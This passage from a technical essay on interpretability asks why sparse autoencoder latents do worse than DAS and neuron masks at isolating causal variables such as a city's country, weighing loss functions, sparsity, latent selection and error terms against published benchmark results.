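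In Pythia-160M, this change raised the average interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points across twelve layers. The score measures how well a language model can predict when a latent is active from a short description of it. If interventions on the latents also worked better, that would count against the variance argument, because putting more weight on variance would have improved the latents. But a latent can have an accurate description and still not give control over the model, as the adjective latent showed.

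Whitening goes in the other direction by equalising the variances. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained matching SAEs with and without it on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*. Two of their tests involve interventions. Spurious correlation removal deletes latents linked to an unwanted attribute, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how much less the classifier relies on it. Targeted probe perturbation deletes latents linked to one class and checks whether accuracy falls only for that class.

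| Test | ReLU SAE | ReLU, whitened | Top-k SAE | Top-k, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

The ReLU SAEs improved a lot on both interventions even though they reconstructed less accurately. The top-k SAEs showed no significant change on either.

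This result may not support the variance argument, because the method doesn't equalise the loss. Sarawatula and Klindt return each reconstruction to the original scale before they compute the squared error, so high-variance directions still count for more. The method changes only the encoder's input and the space in which the L1 penalty applies. The top-k SAEs have no L1 penalty, and they gained nothing on these tests. The gains in ReLU SAEs may therefore come from a sparsity penalty that works better or from easier training, rather than from a change in how squared error weights each direction.

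### Large gains with a reconstruction loss

Some changes leave squared error in place. Removing the dominant component and scoring latents by cosine both gave better latents this way, though neither has a RAVEL score. A method called BeFOND does. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* introduced it in October 2026, and its loss is still a form of reconstruction error plus a sparsity term:

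$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m \frac{e_m^2}{\sigma_m^2} \;+\; \beta \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(r_i \,\|\, \pi_i) \;+\; \text{terms for uncertainty}$$

The first sum is the squared error in each coordinate, divided by a learned noise level. In the second, $r_i$ is the estimated probability that latent $i$ is on for this input, and $\pi_i$ is a learned estimate of how often it is on across all inputs. The loss includes neither the model's output nor any labels.

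These are RAVEL scores on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 524,288 latents in each dictionary.

| Dictionary | Cause | Isolation | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.827 |
| Batch top-k SAE, same training data | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope SAE | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.756 |

Karvonen and colleagues measured 0.87 for a supervised method on the same model. BeFOND closes about two thirds of the gap between the batch top-k SAE and that score. With 16,384 latents, BeFOND still scores 0.786. A method can therefore use a reconstruction loss and achieve much better separation than most SAEs do.

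An ordinary SAE encoder computes each latent in a single pass, but BeFOND updates its latents repeatedly, in ten steps at test time. When one latent accounts for part of the vector, latents with overlapping directions receive less input at the next step. This matters when a city's latents overlap, because evidence for one attribute can look like evidence for another.

The other difference is how quickly BeFOND learns rare directions. Under ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often the latent is active, so a direction active on 0.1% of tokens takes 100 times as long to learn as one active on 10%. BeFOND divides the update by an estimate of this frequency, so rare and common directions improve at the same rate when the estimate matches the data.

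That second difference restores some of the case against squared error. A rare variable may lack a good latent because averaging the loss over all tokens gives it too weak a training signal, even if the best possible dictionary would include it. In that case, a better learning rule would fix the problem without changing the loss.

It isn't clear which change produced BeFOND's gain on RAVEL. Repeated updates alone probably aren't enough, because a comparison method that also updates its latents repeatedly, but learns its directions with Adam, a standard optimiser, scored only 0.685. BeFOND also uses a different sparsity rule. Its latents are probabilities that never reach exactly zero, so its L0 is hard to match to another SAE's. Training BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long as training a batch top-k SAE on the same number of tokens.

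Sparsity could easily explain differences of this size. Among Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents, raising L0 from 22 to 445 increased the RAVEL score from 0.599 to 0.749, while the loss still included squared error.

Reducing absorption had much less effect. RAVEL scores barely moved under *C²R*, which Jin and colleagues published in June 2026. It penalises the use of several similar latents where one would do:

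$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_i^2 \big(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert_2\big)$$

$Z_i$ lists the activations of latent $i$ across a batch of inputs, $j(i)$ is the latent with the most similar direction, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative. Suppose a concept appears with strength 3 on two inputs. If one latent covers both inputs, its activations have a norm of $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$, but if two latents cover one input each, their norms add up to 6. The L1 penalty is 6 in both cases, so it favors neither.

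At an L0 of 100, the penalty cut the absorption rate from 0.19 to 0.07 without making the reconstruction worse for the model's output. Scores on the two deletion tests also improved, from 0.035 to 0.105 on spurious correlation removal and from 0.005 to 0.023 on targeted probe perturbation.

The absorption rate comes from spelling tests, though, and nobody has shown that the penalty also stops a latent for France from absorbing Europe. Deletion is also an easier edit than a swap, which may be why only the deletion tests improved.

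### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have varied only the loss and then scored the dictionaries on a causal variable. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides part of this design by training end-to-end and ordinary SAEs with the same top-k activation function and sparsity, which removes two of the differences that confound the GPT-2 comparison.

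A full experiment could use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where RAVEL data and supervised scores are available. Every SAE would have the same width, encoder, number of active latents and number of training tokens. Only the loss and, in one case, the text would vary:

1. Squared error on general text.
2. KL divergence at the output, on general text.
3. KL divergence at the output, on prompts that ask about cities.
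4. Squared error on general text, plus a loss on labelled swaps. This version reserves a group of latents for each attribute, swaps one group between two cities during training, and penalises wrong answers.

If the second SAE clearly outperformed the first, squared error would be the problem. If the third improved on the first and the second did not, the choice of text would matter more than how the loss measures error. If only the fourth improved, that would suggest that a dictionary needs training that specifies which attributes to separate. Training all four at both a low and a high L0 would show whether a tight limit on active latents hurts the performance of all four.

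The test would need to learn a mask in the same way for every SAE, include neurons and DAS for comparison, and use cities that appear in neither the mask's training nor the labelled swaps. It should report edits both with and without the error term, because end-to-end SAEs have large errors and either choice can put them at a disadvantage. Each loss also needs several training runs, because RAVEL scores vary between runs.

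## What else could explain the gap?

The neuron baseline has no dictionary and no reconstruction loss, so it splits the gap between DAS and SAE latents in Mueller and colleagues' published scores into two parts. For a city's continent in Gemma-2 2B, DAS leads neurons by 9 points, and neurons lead SAE latents by 2. For the answer position in easy multiple-choice questions, DAS leads neurons by 14 points, and neurons lead SAE latents by 12.

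| Variable | Gemma-2: DAS over neurons | Gemma-2: neurons over SAE | Llama-3.1: DAS over neurons | Llama-3.1: neurons over SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City: continent | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| City: country | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| City: language | 8 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Easy questions: answer position | 14 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Easy questions: answer letter | 11 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Science questions: answer position | 13 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
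| Science questions: answer letter | 6 | 12 | 3 | 11 |

Across both models, the gap between DAS and neurons makes up about 70% of the total gap on city attributes and slightly less than half on multiple choice.

### Axes that point the wrong way

Neurons trail DAS because of the direction of their axes, not because they lack information. A mask that includes every coordinate swaps the whole vector, so all of the model's information about the city is available.

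Suppose country lies along one diagonal of two coordinates and language along the other. Paris and another city differ by 2 along the country diagonal but not along the language diagonal. Swapping one coordinate moves the vector by 1 along each diagonal, so it changes the country only halfway and disturbs the language. Swapping both coordinates changes the country fully, but it also changes the language for any pair of cities that differ in language. No mask can separate country from language, whereas DAS can learn the country diagonal.

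Principal components provide similar evidence on the city attributes, which, unlike the easy multiple-choice questions, have enough examples to compute a full set. A full set of principal components only rotates the coordinates, so it loses no information. Yet a mask over them trails DAS by 10 to 13 points, slightly more than a mask over SAE latents, which trails by 8 to 11. A gap of this size can therefore arise even when no information is lost.

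Someone who blames the training loss can rightly object to subtracting DAS's 9-point lead over neurons for continent and holding SAE training responsible for only the other 2 points. An SAE is meant to supply better axes than the raw coordinates. DAS shows that better axes exist, and a dictionary with thousands of candidate directions should have been able to include some of them. The SAE should therefore have recovered part of DAS's lead, but it did worse than the neurons.

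This reply is right, but it applies to SAE training as a whole, including the sparsity rule, the encoder and the choice of text. The breakdown does show that we can't infer how much harm squared error does from the size of the gap with DAS, because an untrained set of axes has most of the same gap on cities.

### Labels and room to search

DAS and the masks over neurons and SAE latents are all trained on the quantity that the benchmark measures, so this training objective cannot explain why latents do worse than neurons. Unlike the masks, DAS can also choose directions.

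Mueller and colleagues let DAS use many directions in the residual stream. For city attributes, it could use an eighth of the stream's dimensions, which is 288 directions in Gemma-2 2B and 512 in Llama-3.1 8B. For the answer letter, it could use half, which is 1,152 directions in Gemma and 2,048 in Llama. In Gemma-2 2B, 288 directions amount to about 660,000 adjustable numbers, while a neuron mask has 2,304.

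If this freedom produced the gap, DAS's lead should be largest where it has the most directions. DAS had only 16 directions for the answer position, fewer than for the answer letter, and both were tested on the same questions. Yet DAS leads neurons by more on position than on letter in all four comparisons. On the easy questions in Gemma-2, for example, it leads by 14 points on position and 11 on letter. Letter scores are closer to 100, which leaves less room for a lead, but the pattern is still the opposite of what capacity alone would produce.

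A flexible search may also find a variable that the model doesn't use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers searches that may use any one-to-one function of the activation vector, including curved ones. It proves that for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some such function makes interchange interventions on the network match the algorithm perfectly. The proof needs a few assumptions, mainly that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can still produce every possible output. It shows that such a function exists, but not that training could find it from limited data.

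Their experiments show that training often can. They used indirect object identification and an algorithm with one variable, the order of the names. They trained maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a curved map, interventions gave the predicted answer essentially every time, even in models with random weights that could not do the task. Linear maps, the kind that DAS learns, instead improved roughly as the model itself learned the task. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect score only at the end of that model's training.

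Ordinary DAS seems to score well mainly when the model has learned something for its linear directions to find, so its lead in MIB is probably not an artefact. Running DAS on copies of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 with random weights would measure how much of its score comes from fitting alone.

The curved variants of DAS that roughly doubled the gap on cities deserve more suspicion, and Arad and colleagues cite this result when they warn about such variants. But the variant with an extra neural network scored 83, 70 and 72 on continent, country and language in Llama-3.1, almost exactly the same as the simpler variant. If the gains came from flexibility alone, the more flexible variant should have gained more. Still, the gap of 8 to 11 points between SAEs and ordinary DAS is the safer one to explain.

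If supervision explains the gap, every method trained without labels should trail DAS, whatever its loss. Neurons, principal components and standard SAEs all do, and so did the end-to-end SAEs tested on GPT-2 small. The strongest counterexample is BeFOND, the dictionary with repeated updates, which used no labels but came close to a supervised method on SAEBench's version of RAVEL. Labels help, but most of the separation seems possible without them.

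### Choosing the right latents

A dictionary could contain good latents for a city's country that are never chosen for swapping. In that case, a better way of choosing latents should close the gap without any change to the dictionary. No selection method will help if the loss is the problem, because the latents are then missing from the dictionary.

Researchers often choose latents by how their activations vary with a concept. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why this can fail. Natural prompts show how the output responds to the variation among those prompts. An edit may push the activation vector in a direction in which the prompts never differ, and two models that behave identically on every prompt can respond differently to that edit. Guo and colleagues prove that, in such cases, no statistic based only on observed activations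 and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of the edit's effect.

They recommend estimating the effect from the gradient instead. If an edit adds $\Delta$ to the activation vector $H$, and $F$ is the model's output score for the answer, the estimate is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

This takes one backward pass per prompt. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the latent that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed that probability, while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large.

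Across four language models, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect of deleting a latent in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear regression on activations. The regression's figures are below chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and many latents never fired at the final token, the only one the regression used. In every combination of model and task, sets of latents chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or regression. These effects may not have been isolated, because Guo and colleagues did not measure whether other attributes stayed the same.

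*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a related finding by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025). They found that how well a latent steers the model depends on whether it mainly captures patterns in the input or has an understandable effect on the output.

These results cast doubt on the SAE scores in the original RAVEL experiments, where Huang and colleagues chose latents with a linear classifier. They are much less relevant to MIB, where the masks already select latents by their effect on the model's answer and SAE latents still do worse than neurons.

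The masks could be undertrained, since Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for good settings. The training schedule allows only about 40 updates on the easy multiple-choice questions, compared with roughly 375 in Gemma-2 and 560 in Llama-3.1 on the science questions. If the SAE masks needed more updates because they cover more units, their shortfall relative to neurons should be smaller on the science questions. The average shortfall is about the same on both sets of questions in Gemma-2, and larger on the science questions in Llama-3.1. The science questions are harder, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it doesn't suggest that more training would remove the gap.

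### Thousands of latents for one attribute

Hoang and colleagues applied SAEBench's trained mask for a city's country to three dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents, and reported how many latents the mask selected.

| SAE | Latents selected for country | Of these, active in at least eight contexts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12,900 | 7,715 |
| Top-k | 2,828 | 1,167 |
| Matryoshka | 3,654 | 1,750 |

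RAVEL's cities lie in 158 countries, so even the shortest list has about 18 latents per country. Between 40% and 59% of the selected latents were active in fewer than eight contexts, as latents that respond to single cities would be. But a latent that rarely fires also gets very little training signal, so some of these may be in the mask by accident. In either case, the mask did not isolate a small set of latents that represents the country.

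Hoang and colleagues also deleted the same latent in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. If a latent represented France and nothing else, deleting it should lower the logit for "France" in every context where it was active. Few latents had such a consistent effect. Latents from the country mask often had effects confined to a small number of directions, but usually several rather than one. A fixed mask therefore has to combine latents whose effects vary with the prompt. However, DAS directions pass through the same later layers, and Hoang and colleagues did not test whether the effects of those directions are more consistent.

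For tasks that depend only on the prompt, such as copying a word from an earlier sequence, the relevant sets were far smaller, with 4 to 78 latents. Deleting nine latents from the top-k SAE reduced accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100% to 18%, while deleting random sets of similarly active latents left it at 94% on average. This shows that standard dictionaries learn latents that matter for such tasks, but not that those latents carry the variable. Hoang and colleagues kept only latents active on at least 90% of a task's prompts, whatever the correct answer was. Such a latent can be essential to copying but contain little information about which word to copy, so swapping it between two prompts might change nothing.

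### Latents that match but never fire

An SAE's decoder may have the right direction for a variable while the encoder never activates the corresponding latent. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied this in a toy model that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions. Bal trained top-k SAEs with 128 latents on the model and matched each feature to the latent with the closest direction. A match usually requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means identical directions.

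In a good SAE with 4 active latents, all 22 features had a match, but 2 of the matching latents never fired when their feature was present. In a worse SAE with 13 active latents, 18 features had a match, and 3 of the matching latents never fired when their feature was present. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77%, from an earlier run of the worse SAE. That figure covers all 22 closest pairs, 17 of which had an inactive latent, but only one of those 17 met the 0.90 standard.

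The two failures in the good SAE had nearly perfect similarities (0.9997 and 0.9998). In both cases, the toy model had placed two features in exactly opposite directions. The SAE learned one latent for the pair, and because an activation cannot be negative, that latent responded to the first feature and stayed at zero for the second. Both features counted as matches because the similarity score ignores sign. Subtracting the latent's direction still turned the second feature on. Someone who tested the latent by steering would therefore conclude that it worked, but a swap would do nothing because the latent is zero on both inputs.

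This failure differs from absorption, which occurs only when one feature implies another. A loss based on the output wouldn't obviously fix it, because it happens when the encoder passes only positive values.

It is unclear how common silent latents are in language models. Bal tested one dictionary for GPT-2 small with 83 concepts. Only 7 had a matching latent, and 1 of those never fired, so silent latents were a smaller problem than missing matches. The same few latents were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

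### What a swap cannot reach

Even a perfect choice of latents leaves the error term in place. Suppose the mask includes every latent. The result is

$$x' = x_b + W_D(h_s - h_b) = x_s + (e_b - e_s)$$

where $e_b$ and $e_s$ are the error terms of the base and source inputs. With neurons or a full set of principal components, the same mask would produce $x_s$ exactly.

If this difference caused the gap, SAE latents should fall short even where swapping everything gives the right answer, as they did on the answer letter in Gemma-2. This mostly doesn't happen in Llama-3.1, where SAE latents reach 99 on the easy questions and 94 on the science questions. Their error terms must therefore contain little information about the letter at the layers with those scores. Averaged over all layers, SAE latents still trail neurons by 6 and 11 points. Errors may be worse at other layers, but the error term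 is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A simple test would be to let the mask treat the error term as one extra unit and either swap it or leave it. If SAE scores then rose to the level of neurons, the missing information would be in the error term.

However, a positive result would not rule out the loss as the cause. Squared error and the sparsity rule together determine what the SAE fails to reconstruct, so a country is left in the error term when giving it a latent would reduce squared error too little to justify under the sparsity rule. Silent latents and poor selection are real alternatives to the loss explanation, because a researcher could in principle fix them without changing the SAE's training objective.

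### Variables spread over many directions

A top-k rule can drop a spread-out variable even when the dictionary is perfect, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* proves that an L1 penalty can do the same. Suppose that random variation with an average squared length of $b^2$ is spread evenly over $k-1$ directions. Spreading it over more directions makes each coefficient smaller, so more of them fall below $\lambda/2$, the threshold at which the penalty turns a latent off. With $u = \lambda\sqrt{k-1}/(2b)$, the average squared length of what the SAE recovers from the spread-out part is at most

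$$b^2\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

which falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. Here are the exact values for $b = 10$ and $\lambda = 2$.

| Directions that share the variation | Squared length recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 400 | 1% |

The variation is equally large in every row, so squared error gives it the same total weight in each. Only the penalty on activations differs between rows.

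Changing how the loss measures reconstruction might help, but only to a limited extent. If each squared error counted $s$ times as much, the threshold would fall to $\lambda/(2s)$, so a loss based on the output could preserve a spread-out variable if the output were sensitive enough to it. But under a top-k rule that allows 50 active latents, an SAE cannot represent 100 independent coefficients on one token, however the loss measures error. At best, it can learn latents for particular combinations, which splits the variable into many specific pieces. This could explain the thousands of latents in the country masks.

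Experiments in the same paper on latents thought to track reasoning fit this account. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 latents that best distinguished reasoning from other text. They inserted a few words that strongly activated each latent into text without reasoning, and between 45% and 90% of the latents responded. A language model then wrote counterexamples for the remaining latents they examined, and none of those latents reliably tracked reasoning. The dictionaries seem to have captured stable cues, such as the word "wait", instead of the varied process behind them. However, a city's country is a much simpler concept than reasoning, and these experiments included no swaps.

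MIB offers a rough check on whether it matters how many directions a variable is spread across. DAS needed no more than 16 directions for the answer position. If spread were the main problem, SAE latents should do relatively well on position and worse on variables that take up more of the space. Instead, they trail neurons by 8 to 14 points on position, 6 to 12 on the answer letter, and only 1 to 4 on city attributes. But Mueller and colleagues chose the number of directions in advance, so the letter and the city attributes may need far fewer than they gave DAS.

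The best support for the sparsity explanation is still that loosening the limit on active latents improves RAVEL scores without any change to the squared-error loss. We would not expect that improvement if poor selection or supervision explained the gap.

### Variables the model may not have

Every score so far depends on an algorithm that a researcher proposed. If the model uses a different algorithm, the dictionary may miss one of the proposed variables because the model doesn't compute it.

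If a model lacks a variable, all methods should score low on it, as they did on the carry-the-one variable in Gemma-2. A missing variable therefore wouldn't explain a gap between methods.

A gap can appear when DAS finds something that only correlates with the variable being tested. In Llama-3.1, DAS led SAE latents by 16 points on the carried 1, more than on any city attribute. But DAS had probably found the tens digit instead, so most of that lead may come from the tens digit.

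The city tests include a safeguard against this. Half of the source prompts ask about a different attribute of the source city, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences that mention the city, which give DAS no question or answer format to exploit. DAS generally scored lower for country in Gemma-2 with the Wikipedia sentences, but it still found a clear signal at the city's name in the middle layers, where swapping the whole vector scored about 50 or less. So the model does seem to store a city's country in a way that can be changed at least partly separately from the city's other attributes, and this explanation doesn't account for the SAE's shortfall on cities.

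An SAE might also score badly because it recovered the variables of an algorithm that nobody proposed. Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that several different algorithms can fit the same network. To test this explanation, researchers could look for small groups of latents that change the answers predictably when swapped, and only then try to name what the swaps had changed. If such groups were common, the low scores would come from testing for the wrong variables rather than from a poor dictionary.

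### Are known variables the wrong test?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend SAEs on different grounds in *Position*. They argue that the disappointing results come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs or making a model's answers less flattering. In one evaluation they describe, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better across 113 tasks than those trained on raw activations. In another, prompting and fine-tuning steered a model better than SAE latents did. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it would give SAE research lower priority.

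Peng and colleagues say that SAEs are most useful for finding unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a headline or which concepts a model represents while it adds two numbers. An SAE provides a list of candidates that nobody had to write down in advance. DAS and neuron masks cannot do this because they need a named variable and labels first. By this standard, MIB compares SAEs with other methods on a task that suits those methods better.

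This is a reasonable argument about what SAEs are for, but it doesn't explain the gap or conflict with the claim that the reconstruction loss causes it. Peng and colleagues partly attribute the poor detection results to reconstruction, since a reconstructed activation contains less information than the original.

The strength of this defence of SAEs depends on the kind of discovery. Researchers studying what draws readers to a headline only need a latent whose activation tracks a recognisable concept in the text, and they don't have to change that concept inside the model. But researchers studying addition want to know what the model uses to compute its answer. Once they have a candidate from an SAE, they have to change it and see whether the answer changes as expected. By then the concept has been named, and the test is the same kind of intervention that MIB scores.

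Variables are also harder to discover if the dictionary merges them. If a model stores a city's country separately, but someone who doesn't know this finds only latents for Paris, London and Tokyo, they won't learn that from the latents.
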